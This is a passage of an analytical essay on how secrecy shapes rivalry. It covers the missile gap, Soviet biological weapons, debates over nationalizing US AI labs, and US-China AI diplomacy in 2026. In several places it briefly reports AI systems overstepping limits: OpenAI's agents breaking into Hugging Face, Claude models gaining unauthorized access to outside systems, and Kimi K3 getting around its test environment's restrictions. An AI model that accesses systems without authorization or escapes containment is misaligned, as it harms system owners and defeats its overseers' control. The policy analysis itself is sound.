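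The case also gives some support to people who want strict security at laboratories. Holloway believes that Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the stolen information, but more slowly. Better security at Los Alamos would probably have lengthened the American lead, but it would not have stopped Stalin from trying to build a bomb.

### The missile gap

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Many Americans came to believe the Soviets would soon have far more of these missiles than the United States. Foreigners could not travel in most of the Soviet Union, so they could not go and count the missiles. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of declassified documents and commentary, reproduces an internal history that compares the official forecast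 of early 1960 with what American analysts later established.

| | Soviet launchers in fact | Joint forecast of the intelligence agencies | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mid-1960** | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| **Mid-1961** | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| **Mid-1962** | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| **Mid-1963** | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The forecasters had watched the flight tests by radar and assumed that the Soviets would deploy the missile they were testing. It flew well, but it was enormous, needed a lot of equipment at every launch site and used a fuel that could not stay in its tanks for long. In about 1958 Soviet leaders apparently decided to build only a few and wait for a smaller model, a decision that American analysts had no way to see.

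There were hints that American forecasts of Soviet missiles were too high. In November 1958 a panel of outside experts expected 20 to 30 more Soviet missile tests by the following July, but by August they had counted only 15. They concluded that the Soviets were not in a rush, though they still forecast 400 to 500 missiles. CIA analysts estimated that a force of about that size would need up to half a million construction workers, and they could find no sign of them. The Air Force replied that American intelligence must be missing something, which was difficult to refute because the Soviet Union was so closed.

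Secrecy only partly caused the American fear of a missile gap. In February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, announced that his country was mass-producing intercontinental missiles. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, he told his son that the real number mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. He could not have kept up this bluff if foreigners had been free to look around the country. But an equally closed Soviet Union that made no such boasts would probably have caused less alarm, though still some. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), a draft talking paper, attributes the crisis to the impression that real Soviet successes in rocketry made on everyone from analysts to the public. It also says that the agency's own estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, a conclusion the CIA had an interest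 in reaching.

The US Air Force's interests made the error larger. In the August 1960 estimate, the Army and Navy expected the Soviets to have about 50 missiles by mid-1961, while the Air Force expected about 200. The Air Force stood to gain from a large Soviet threat, and the other services did not want its share of the budget to grow. The Army and Navy figure was still about twelve times too high, so secrecy and boasting could produce a large error even among people with no reason to exaggerate.

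Election politics also strengthened belief in a missile gap. Until January 1960 the Pentagon gave Congress figures for what the Soviets could build, not what they probably would build, and critics compared these with actual American plans. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his presidential campaign. In *Of myths and missiles*, Day rejects the common story that officials kept Kennedy uninformed until he took office.

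According to the National Park Service's history of the Minuteman missile, Eisenhower's administration could not publicly deny the missile gap without revealing how it spied on the Soviet Union. This account probably overstates how much the administration knew, since photographs from the U-2 spy plane had not settled how many missiles the Soviets had deployed. Eisenhower also stopped the flights for sixteen months, partly because he hoped for an arms control agreement, and they ended for good when the Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960.

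Satellite photographs settled the question of the missile gap. The first successful Corona mission, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that the gap was a hoax, but CIA analysts did not think his word was enough. In September the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers in *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), which the State Department has since published.

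They did this with good coverage of only a little over half of the likeliest areas. At eight launchers per complex, which the analysts thought typical of the new sites, 140 Soviet launchers would have meant about eighteen complexes. If each complex had an even chance of lying in the photographed half, the chance of seeing no more than one was about 1 in 14,000. The photographs showed at most one finished complex, at Plesetsk in the north, and a few under construction. The calculation would fail if the Soviets knew where the satellites were looking and built elsewhere, but it shows how an incomplete search can rule out a large hidden force.

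The new estimate was still too high for 1961, but its forecast of 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963 was about right. The Air Force dissented again, citing the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy as part of its evidence for a large missile force.

By then the United States was already responding. It started or sped up about a dozen strategic attack programs after Sputnik, and Bird and Bird think it was ahead in deployed missiles by 1961 and probably by 1959. The build-up continued after the estimate was corrected. *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, a later Pentagon planning memorandum, gives an approved force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

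Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, looked back on these decisions in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967). According to a paraphrase on Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, he said that the Soviet Union had few missiles in 1961 but could build many more, and that Washington, unsure of Soviet intentions, insured itself with Minuteman missiles and submarine-launched Polaris missiles. Satellite photographs showed how many launchers the Soviet Union had, but not what its leaders planned to do next. The mistaken forecasts probably made the American build-up larger and faster, but they were not its only cause.

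### Soviet biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States later destroyed its stocks. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned these weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its program, largely through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

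Ken Alibek, who became deputy head of Biopreparat, recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement that the United States was giving up offensive biological weapons work. They thought the Americans had only hidden their program better. The United States had in fact ended its offensive work and kept a defensive program, but Moscow could not confirm this while the laboratories were closed to outsiders, and a government planning to cheat would have made the same announcement.

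American counterintelligence may have made matters worse. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, has argued that the FBI used double agents to feed Moscow false hints of a continuing American weapons program. If so, Soviet intelligence officers would naturally have trusted these secret hints more than the government's truthful public statements.

In December 1991 Alibek toured several American sites, including a former production plant in Arkansas, and came away convinced that the United States had no weapons program. By his account, some of his colleagues still wanted to report that the Americans were cheating. Even inspections may not persuade people who have already made up their minds, as happened with Iraq before the 2003 invasion.

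It is less certain that disbelief caused the Soviet program. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, its generals wanted them, and some of its leading biologists wanted money for genetics. Former officials also have a reason to say they thought they were catching up with the Americans. The safer conclusion is that a true but unverifiable public promise did not reassure Moscow enough for it to stop.

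The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program did not set off an arms race, and the United States did not resume its own offensive work. An anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed at least 66 people and made Western governments suspicious, but they learned the program's scale only after a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

### When hiding pays

Some weapons are useful only while the enemy doesn't know about them. Revealing such a weapon helps rivals defend against it, but hiding it brings a state no political benefit, because rivals don't know how strong the state is. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses the film *Dr. Strangelove* to illustrate this problem. In the film, the Soviets build a device to deter any attack but fail to tell anyone in time.

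Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, examine how states in long peacetime rivalries decide whether to reveal or hide a capability. They find that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if it could be duplicated, and if the rival might be unable to counter it. A state has most reason to hide a capability that is irreplaceable and easy to defend against once known. According to Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, Green and Long were challenging the conventional view of the costs and benefits of disclosure. Under that view, states have little reason ever to reveal their capabilities.

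A government has good reason to hide an AI system's ability to break into a rival's networks through unknown software flaws, because the rival could repair the flaws. This reason doesn't apply to the system's score on a general test of scientific reasoning, which gives the rival nothing to repair. A government could therefore conceal particular abilities for sound military reasons and still publish a good deal about its overall progress. But a rival would probably suspect that the most dangerous abilities had been left out, and so would find the published information less reassuring.

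Green and Long worry that rivals will underestimate a hidden strength, but Compton and the missile forecasters overestimated rivals whose weakness was hidden. The difference may lie in how much the observers had already seen. German physicists were famous and Sputnik passed overhead, so Americans had enough evidence to be frightened but not enough to measure the threat. The world had seen almost nothing of Biopreparat, and the West underestimated it for years. If so, a company that releases astonishing products and then goes silent will alarm other governments more than one they have never noticed, and the leading AI companies are all famous already.

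### How much four cases can support

| What was hidden | What the rival believed | What was true | What the rival did | What ended the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic research | Germany might have a bomb by 1943 | A modest research project | Built its own bomb | Captured papers and scientists, 1944–45 |
| The American bomb project | The Americans were working on a bomb | They were | Started small; began a crash program after Hiroshima | Little error to end |
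| The size of the Soviet missile force | 140–200 launchers by mid-1961 | 4 | Built up its own missiles | Satellites and a spy, 1960–61 |
| American biological research after 1969 | The weapons program continued in secret | Only defensive work continued | Expanded its own weapons program | Visits to American sites, 1991, for some |

Three large errors in four cases is not a reliable estimate of how often rivals misjudge secret programs, because these cases are famous for having frightened somebody or led to an arms race. A secret program that worried nobody leaves little trace in its rivals' archives, and historians have less reason to write about it. Including South Africa's bomb, which set off no race, would change the proportion, and so would considering what the Americans believed about the Soviet biological program. Every case in the table also involves the United States and a deadly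 enemy, and none of the hidden programs belonged to a company with products to sell.

The cases show that governments don't always ignore what they cannot see, and that intelligent officials with large budgets can be wrong by a factor of thirty or more. The cases are not enough to estimate how likely Beijing is to make a similar mistake about an American AI laboratory.

The time it took to correct these errors may matter most for AI. Americans feared a large German program for more than two years after Germany had decided against one. Belief in the missile gap lasted about four years, and Soviet disbelief about biological weapons lasted more than twenty. The evidence that corrected these errors eventually came from an invading army, a new kind of satellite and a tour of the sites, respectively. Governments may have time to find comparable evidence if AI takes years to go far beyond human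 ability, but if it takes months, they will probably have to act on their first guess.

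## Government control and how China reads American AI policy

Foreign analysts have to guess why a company has locked down its laboratory. They learn more when a government takes one over, because the government usually has to pass a law, find the money and give a reason. These steps reveal something about what it wants and who will decide how to use whatever the laboratory builds. Nationalization is therefore evidence about a state's intentions as well as its capabilities, and there is little doubt about those intentions if the government says openly that it means to win a race.

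### The Commission's Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, quote the recommendation and argue that the United States already seemed to be moving in that direction. They point to new export controls on chips and models, President Biden's order to speed up AI infrastructure, and President Trump's support for Stargate, a privately funded data center venture.

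Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* criticizes the Commission's report for describing the plan only in a short passage and never justifying it, even though the report found the United States ahead in many of the technologies it reviewed. Foreign readers had little to go on except the plan's aim, which was to win a race, and its name, which came from the Manhattan Project, a secret military program that built a weapon for a government at war. A subsidy for civilian data centers might have satisfied the recommendation, but a cautious official in Beijing would hardly assume that the United States meant only that.

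The Commission only advises. Others took up its idea, and Harris and Harris cited it as a sign of growing calls for government involvement, but the Commission's emphasis seems to have shifted. In August 2026 its vice-chair, Mike Kuiken, called a national data strategy its most important recommendation, according to *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026) on the Chinese news site 观察者网. The Commission issued 30 recommendations that November, and Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) listed their main themes as AI, chips and data security.

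### If the prize is dominance

Katzke and Futerman's objection starts from the premise, held by supporters of such a project, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Nuclear powers have avoided war with one another partly because each remains vulnerable to the others. A superintelligent system might end this, for example by disabling a rival's nuclear forces through cyberattacks. Chinese strategists write about "asymmetric strategic stability", which depends on keeping this mutual vulnerability. If they believed that an American project was about to remove it, they would have to choose between permanent subordination and military action.

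Katzke and Futerman think Chinese leaders might calculate that a limited conventional attack, or even a small nuclear strike, could stop the project without provoking full nuclear retaliation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to escalate to war.

This argument works best against people who want the project because it would bring dominance. It has less force against those who want public ownership to keep a dangerous technology away from oligarchs. It also applies to private laboratories, since a company about to build such a weapon would threaten China just as much. Anyone who claims that nationalization makes things worse therefore has to explain how state ownership adds to the threat.

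The analyst in a rival state again starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that the American effort is a bid for dominance. Suppose six in ten governments making such a bid would take over their leading laboratory, and one in ten other governments would do so for other reasons. News of a takeover should then raise her suspicion to 40 per cent. A lockdown raised it to only about 12 per cent, on the assumption that most cautious companies would lock down too. She may also expect a government to put a model to military use sooner than a company would, which would make a real bid more dangerous. But sabotaging a government site is closer to an act of war than sabotaging a company, so her minister might hesitate longer.

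A very large budget is no longer a sign that a state is behind an AI program, because private companies can already outspend the Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman put that project's cost at about $30 billion in today's money, while Stargate's investors have promised between $100 billion and $500 billion.

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) propose a large national program that would avoid alarming rival states. Their model is the Apollo program, which was public and led by civilians. Matt Chessen is a former American diplomat at RAND, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They reject the idea that AGI is a "wonder weapon" and expect it to be useful across the whole economy. They warn that copying the Manhattan Project could start the militarized race that Washington wants to avoid, and that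 China, which is good at building power stations and other huge projects, might win it.

A civilian program that publishes its goals would probably be less frightening than a secret military one. But Chessen and Martell also recommend their program as a way to enhance America's "global AI dominance", and they call the most expensive models critical national assets that need protection from theft. A Chinese official could read their article and conclude that the program differed from a military one only in its branding. Apollo was also a race against the Soviet Union, but neither country had to fear that the other would use the moon against it.

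### What travellers heard in China

An American project would provoke Beijing in this way only if Chinese leaders believed that superintelligence is possible and would matter as much as its American supporters think, and it isn't obvious that they do. Mint (2026) reports that some engineers at China's best laboratories regard an AI apocalypse as a distant, first-world problem. The people who build and regulate the country's leading models don't think those models are this century's equivalent of nuclear weapons.

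Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, published his notes from a two-week trip as *Why a US AI "Manhattan Project" could backfire*. His impression was that China's AI industry had plenty of skill but lacked money and political backing. He asked people what might lead Beijing to take AI more seriously. Most said they didn't know, but one suggestion was that a prominent state-led American project would do it fastest, especially if its stated goal was American dominance. Todd concluded that calling for a Manhattan Project might backfire on people who want to preserve the American lead.

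This evidence is very thin because it is one suggestion from unnamed people, made in answer to a visitor's hypothetical question, and most of the others he asked had no answer. People who work in AI may also know little about what would prompt the Politburo to act. Still, the suggestion is plausible, since Stalin ordered his crash program only after seeing what an American state project could do.

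*Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* quotes a podcast transcript in which Hsu, a visitor to China, describes many conversations about AI and the "chip war" in 2024. He says the scientists and investors he met were quietly confident that nothing the United States did would stop China's rise. Nathan Labenz, who spent two weeks in China in 2026, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* that nobody there talked about a race. He thinks Chinese people see American chip controls and talk of winning as an attempt to keep their country down. He links this view to the "century of humiliation", when stronger foreign powers imposed their will on China.

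Labenz's evidence is anecdotal as well. His conversations took place under rules that forbid naming the speakers, and he has strong views about what American policy should be. People can also refuse to call AI development a race while pursuing it as fast as they can. But by the time he visited, Beijing already took AI seriously, and no American Manhattan Project for AI had prompted it to do so.

### Would ownership make any difference to Beijing?

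Nationalization would be less of a shock if Beijing already regards American laboratories as arms of the state. Americans often criticize China's policy of civil-military fusion, which puts civilian technology at the army's disposal, but Labenz thinks they judge their own military-industrial complex much less harshly. The notes to his episode mention a presidential order of June 2026 on access to models before release and a Pentagon threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The act lets the president direct private industry. The companies' recruitment of former intelligence officers is also consistent with seeing them as arms of the state.

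If the analyst thinks ownership is a formality, she should learn little from a takeover. Suppose she expects four in ten governments that don't seek dominance to take over their AI projects anyway, instead of one in ten. A takeover then raises her estimate of the chance that the government seeks dominance from 10 to only about 14 per cent.

But the Pentagon's threat also supports the opposite view, since a ministry does not usually have to threaten its own subordinates. Beijing can see from the public quarrels between American companies and officials that no single person is directing the effort. A government takeover would end, or at least hide, many of those quarrels, which should worry a rival even if it already suspects close cooperation.

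Defenders of government control can also argue that a state can make promises that a company can't. Anthropic can publish test results and invite inspectors, but it can't promise that the American armed forces will limit their use of AI, or that OpenAI will stop when Anthropic does. A government could promise both, but it wouldn't have to own the companies to do so. For example, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit privately owned chemical plants, because the governments that signed the Chemical Weapons Convention require the owners to let them in.

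*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge, comes closest to combining state control with inspection. Belfield proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies that would begin with a pilot project. If the pilot went well, the members would invest more and then absorb the remaining frontier projects. This could concentrate the largest training runs at a few heavily guarded sites, so inspectors would have far fewer places to visit. He also proposes a registry to track advanced chips and an international agency that would eventually audit data centers.

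The order of steps in Belfield's plan is a problem because it leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase, after the partnership has absorbed the other frontier projects. China would first have to watch the West pool its best researchers and chips in a closed project, possibly for years, before anyone offered it assurances. A government that wanted to reassure Beijing would probably have to start talks during the pilot.

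Belfield's proposed incentive, under which only countries with certified regulation could import the most advanced chips, might also be hard to sell. Beijing could see it as a way to get chips that Washington now denies it, or as the present export controls with international approval. The scheme also relies on frontier training continuing to need enormous numbers of chips. Belfield acknowledges that large improvements in algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case for it.

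### What Washington has done

By December 2026 the United States had not nationalized a frontier laboratory. The Genesis Mission, a national campaign to use AI that Trump ordered in November 2025, was the closest in name to the Commission's proposal. Zhang's *Likening Trump’s AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken* rejects the comparison because Washington does not own the source of innovation. It describes the government as an ordinary customer for services it neither controls nor understands.

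The US government moved closer to the AI companies during 2026. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six firms, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. His administration prefers the term "super intelligence", or SI, to "artificial intelligence". According to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. A few days later, Gizmodo reported that Trump had chosen Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

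Appointing an intelligence chief is reasonable if the main worry is spies, but an analyst in Beijing could take it as a sign that the security services are now involved in frontier AI. She would also notice the military's plans to expand its use of AI and drones. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, an Epoch Times article, reports that Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September for this purpose.

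Other American measures directly targeted China. An Energy Department notice of 27 October said that the Department of Homeland Security had ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). On 16 November, Washington tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centers, according to CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*. Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen three days later.

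According to Frudd, Trump also stated the aim himself after the summit, saying that "whoever wins SI wins". The administration has therefore sent much of the message that critics feared a Manhattan Project would send, without starting one. It has said that it is in a race, that the winner will gain a great deal and that America must stay ahead, and leaving the laboratories in private hands does little to soften this message.

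### What Chinese officials complain about

If American secrecy were Beijing's main fear, one would expect Chinese officials to complain about it. In 2026 they mostly complained about other things.

Claude Mythos is the best test of whether secrecy frightens rivals, because Anthropic announced that the model could find security flaws in software automatically but restricted who could use it. Mint reports that an alarmed Beijing pushed Chinese companies to match Mythos, and that the Chinese company Z.AI said in August that it had. This resembles the start of the chain of events that critics of secrecy describe, in which a frightened rival races harder. But Beijing was reacting to an ability that Anthropic had made public, and hiding Mythos altogether would probably have delayed the alarm.

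The restrictions may also have made matters worse by excluding some organizations. A flaw-finding model helps those who have it repair their own systems, while organizations without access have to wait. A government can resent this exclusion even if it has no doubts about what the model can do. Chinese developers use the restrictions as a selling point, arguing that security teams can inspect and adapt models whose weights are public, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company, in July, Hugging Face used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to investigate because the more restricted American models were less useful for the work.

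On 13 September Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger the country's critical information infrastructure. He called AI the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" and the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States. He also listed threats to Communist Party rule, data security and the armed forces. He called for China to comprehensively strengthen AI security, and this kind of response to a rival's capability is how a security dilemma usually continues.

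Xi Jinping had spoken more generally in July, at an AI conference in Shanghai. He said AI should always remain under human control and asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others. That request could apply to almost any security dilemma. Mint takes it as a veiled reference to the American ban on exporting the best AI chips, which is a more natural reading than a complaint about guarded laboratories.

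The clearest example of mistrust came after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development on 12 September. He also wrote that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger" to the world and that the United States should keep its chip controls. Two days later a spokesman for China's foreign ministry dismissed such calls as fearmongering from a Cold War playbook. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times, quotes Xin Qiang of Fudan University, who warned against using AI governance to lock in existing advantages or constrain other countries' development.

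Amodei's offer to slow down was unwelcome, even to a government that fears a hidden breakthrough, because he proposed to slow down only as far as the American lead allowed and to keep China from catching up in the meantime. The Global Times article also reports that Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems, and that OpenAI had announced that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached a critical level of cyber capability. These disclosures of American progress and failures did not make the newspaper any friendlier.

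In November, Chen Jing, an analyst at a Beijing research institute, told the Global Times that export controls on chips and investment scrutiny could raise costs and split supply chains. The complaint has some basis, since the restrictions do hold China back. A US commission attributes the large gap in computing power mainly to them, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), which relays a CNBC report.

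Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative to the United Nations, perhaps came closest of any official to raising the danger of misperception. At the UN in September, he asked governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race. Secrecy can cause miscalculation, but Sun was talking about military AI in general, and The Straits Times mentions no complaint from him about closed laboratories.

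Chinese officials and state media object most often to American efforts to hold China back, especially chip export controls, and after that to what American models can do. Secrecy is not their main complaint, so their statements offer little direct support for the fear that locking down AI projects will provoke Beijing.

However, public statements don't reliably show what a government privately fears. Complaining about export controls might get it chips, but it gains nothing by admitting that its spies can't tell how far a rival has got. American laboratories were also fairly easy to follow in 2026, when they published system cards, disclosed accidents and sold most of their models to anyone who would pay. Governments that have no reason to complain about secrecy yet might do so after a real lockdown.

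Chip controls could also keep each country from understanding the other's AI, as people fear lockdowns would. Labenz worries that the two countries' chips and methods will become so different that neither can judge the other's capabilities, which he thinks could turn competition into a cold or even a hot war. Both sides now build similar models in similar ways, so an American engineer can usually make sense of a Chinese result, but she might not be able to after ten years of separate development. Labenz adds that the controls have already discouraged Chinese and American researchers from working together on safety.

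### China's own closed doors

China does not keep the same things secret as the United States does. Chinese companies release many of their models openly and publish much of their research in English. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in August, the model got around the restrictions in its test environment. Foreigners could discover this for themselves, which they often cannot do with an unreleased American model.

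Chinese authorities are more protective of the people who build the models. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that they had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information about China's progress. Officials also worried that the US government might detain an executive to use as a bargaining chip.

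The Commission met the same caution in July 2026, on its first visit to China in seven years. Kuiken complained of a cool reception and said his delegation had failed to get many of the meetings it wanted. Denis Simon, who has long studied Chinese technology, told reporters that Beijing sees the Commission as a participant in American policy, not a neutral fact-finder. In his view, Beijing sees risks and little strategic benefit in letting the heads of technology companies speak candidly to the Commission's members.

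That is a sensible calculation about a body that recommends restrictions on China, but it left the commissioners knowing less than they might have. In their next report, they told Congress that the Chinese military was seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips. A few frank meetings would not have changed that finding, but they might have helped the commissioners judge what Chinese companies intended to do with their models.

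American officials complain more about what China's models can do than about what China hides. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in November that AI-based attacks came from Chinese models and that the best defense was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. The remarks Frudd quotes include no evidence for the claim. Much like Chen Yixin in his article, Bessent treats the rival country's models as a threat and his own country's progress as protection.

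### The talks of 2026

The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi's state visit followed, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two countries would continue the dialogue in November and set up a channel for AI-related incidents. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead both the AI dialogue and the trade talks. They can therefore exchange concessions on AI for concessions on tariffs, and chips are the obvious thing for China to ask for.

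The United States and China did not fully agree on the terminology for their AI talks. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the White House said both leaders had accepted the term "SI", while the Chinese foreign ministry announced a "China-US AI Dialogue".

Bessent gave the fullest account of the American purpose on 10 November. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release. This would help Beijing understand American caution better, but it would still have to guess at American progress, because a government can explain how it tests models without saying how its latest one performed.

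The incident channel is meant for more immediate misunderstandings. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, imagined AI agents getting into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure on their own, much as OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He found it unclear how either government could assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A phone line would help if someone answers it and the other side believes what they say. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that there was no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

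Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included this. The Chinese version said that AI should remain under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). Neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

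In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding seems to cover more, though an outsider would find it very hard to tell whether an officer had made a decision or only approved a machine's recommendation.

Shenzhen shows that a government can make a commitment about AI without owning a laboratory, but also that such a commitment can reveal little about the laboratories. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

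The two governments confirmed the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan by 聯合新聞網. Three days earlier, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, had suggested that they turn to what developers must do before releasing a system. There seems to be no public account of whether they did, or of what else the meeting produced.

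## How secrecy blocks verification, and what can be checked anyway

The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen came with no public method for checking compliance. A binding limit on frontier AI would need one, because in a trust dilemma each side holds back only while it believes the other is doing the same. Most ways of checking require a state to show its rivals something it would rather hide. A government that has locked down its laboratories may therefore be unable to prove that it is keeping its promise.

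### Why states rarely limit their arms

Arms races are expensive, and both sides would usually be better off agreeing not to run them, but such agreements are rare. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states refuse the necessary inspections because inspectors who can see whether a country is building forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. They think the common explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, can't be the whole story, because a state could prove its honesty by opening its territory to enough inspection.

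In one model, a state could arm in secret while another watches it. The watcher makes concessions in return for restraint and withdraws them if it discovers cheating. Suppose the concessions are worth 20 to the state that could arm. A secret attempt to build a weapon costs it 1, and a working weapon would leave it 60 better off than being caught would. If the attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, cheating is worth 6 minus 1, or 5, before counting any lost concessions. The state loses the concessions if the watcher detects the attempt, or if the attempt succeeds and the state reveals the weapon to demand more. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the watcher can detect about 17 per cent of unfinished attempts. If the chance of success rises to 30 per cent, the watcher has to detect about 79 per cent.

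Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. It rises when a state can arm quickly or would gain a great deal by cheating, and it is harder to meet when civilian work resembles forbidden work. All three conditions probably hold for frontier AI, at least if takeoff is fast.

There is also a maximum amount of inspection a deal can allow, called the security requirement. The more inspectors learn about a country's defenses, the better their own government would do in a war against it, and at some point attacking becomes more attractive than keeping the deal. The inspecting government can't credibly promise to ignore what its inspectors have learned, so the inspected state won't let them learn that much.

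An agreement that depends on inspection is therefore possible only if the least transparency that would expose cheating (t_min) is no more than the most the inspected state can bear (t_max), where t is the chance of detecting a violation. Suppose the state in the example can safely reveal enough for the watcher to detect half of all attempts. A deal is then possible if a secret weapon has a 10 per cent chance of success, but not if it has a 30 per cent chance.

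If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible in this model, however tempting it was to cheat. If spies and satellites alone can provide the minimum transparency a deal needs, the two sides don't need inspectors. The model leaves out false alarms, and Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that frequent ones would make deals harder to sustain. False alarms matter for AI because a foreign analyst can easily mistake a cloud computing service for a bid for dominance.

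### Palaces, battleships and missile factories

Iraq suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programs by 1996, but continued to obstruct the inspectors who came to confirm it. Saddam Hussein had good reason to fear inspections, because the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors needed to see Saddam's palaces, which were big enough to hide a weapons program, and to question the security office that had concealed Iraq's weapons work. But he lived in those palaces, and the same office ran his bodyguards. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

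Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this tradeoff Iraq would have accepted the inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. Their explanation of Iraq's obstruction is persuasive, because nearly all of the obstruction took place at palaces and security sites. Their claim about the war is more doubtful, because Iraq planned to restart its programs once sanctions ended, and the United States, which was already sponsoring coups, might have found another reason to invade. Still, a state that turns inspectors away from an AI laboratory may have a reason other than hiding a violation.

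States sometimes refuse inspections to hide weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have shown how little it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried that revealing the "bareness of the cupboard" might lead France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it. An AI project that has fallen behind could refuse inspectors for the same reason, and its rivals could assume it is hiding a breakthrough.

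The great powers agreed to limit battleships in the Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, which had no provision for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Satellites later let states count missile silos. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with the success of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, after a similar American proposal for a freeze had failed in 1964.

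The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 covered missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could easily miss. The United States first proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time. It then realized it couldn't accept such inspections itself, because Soviet inspectors would have seen its stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. The negotiators settled on access to a single production facility, with a sensor to check the missiles that came out.

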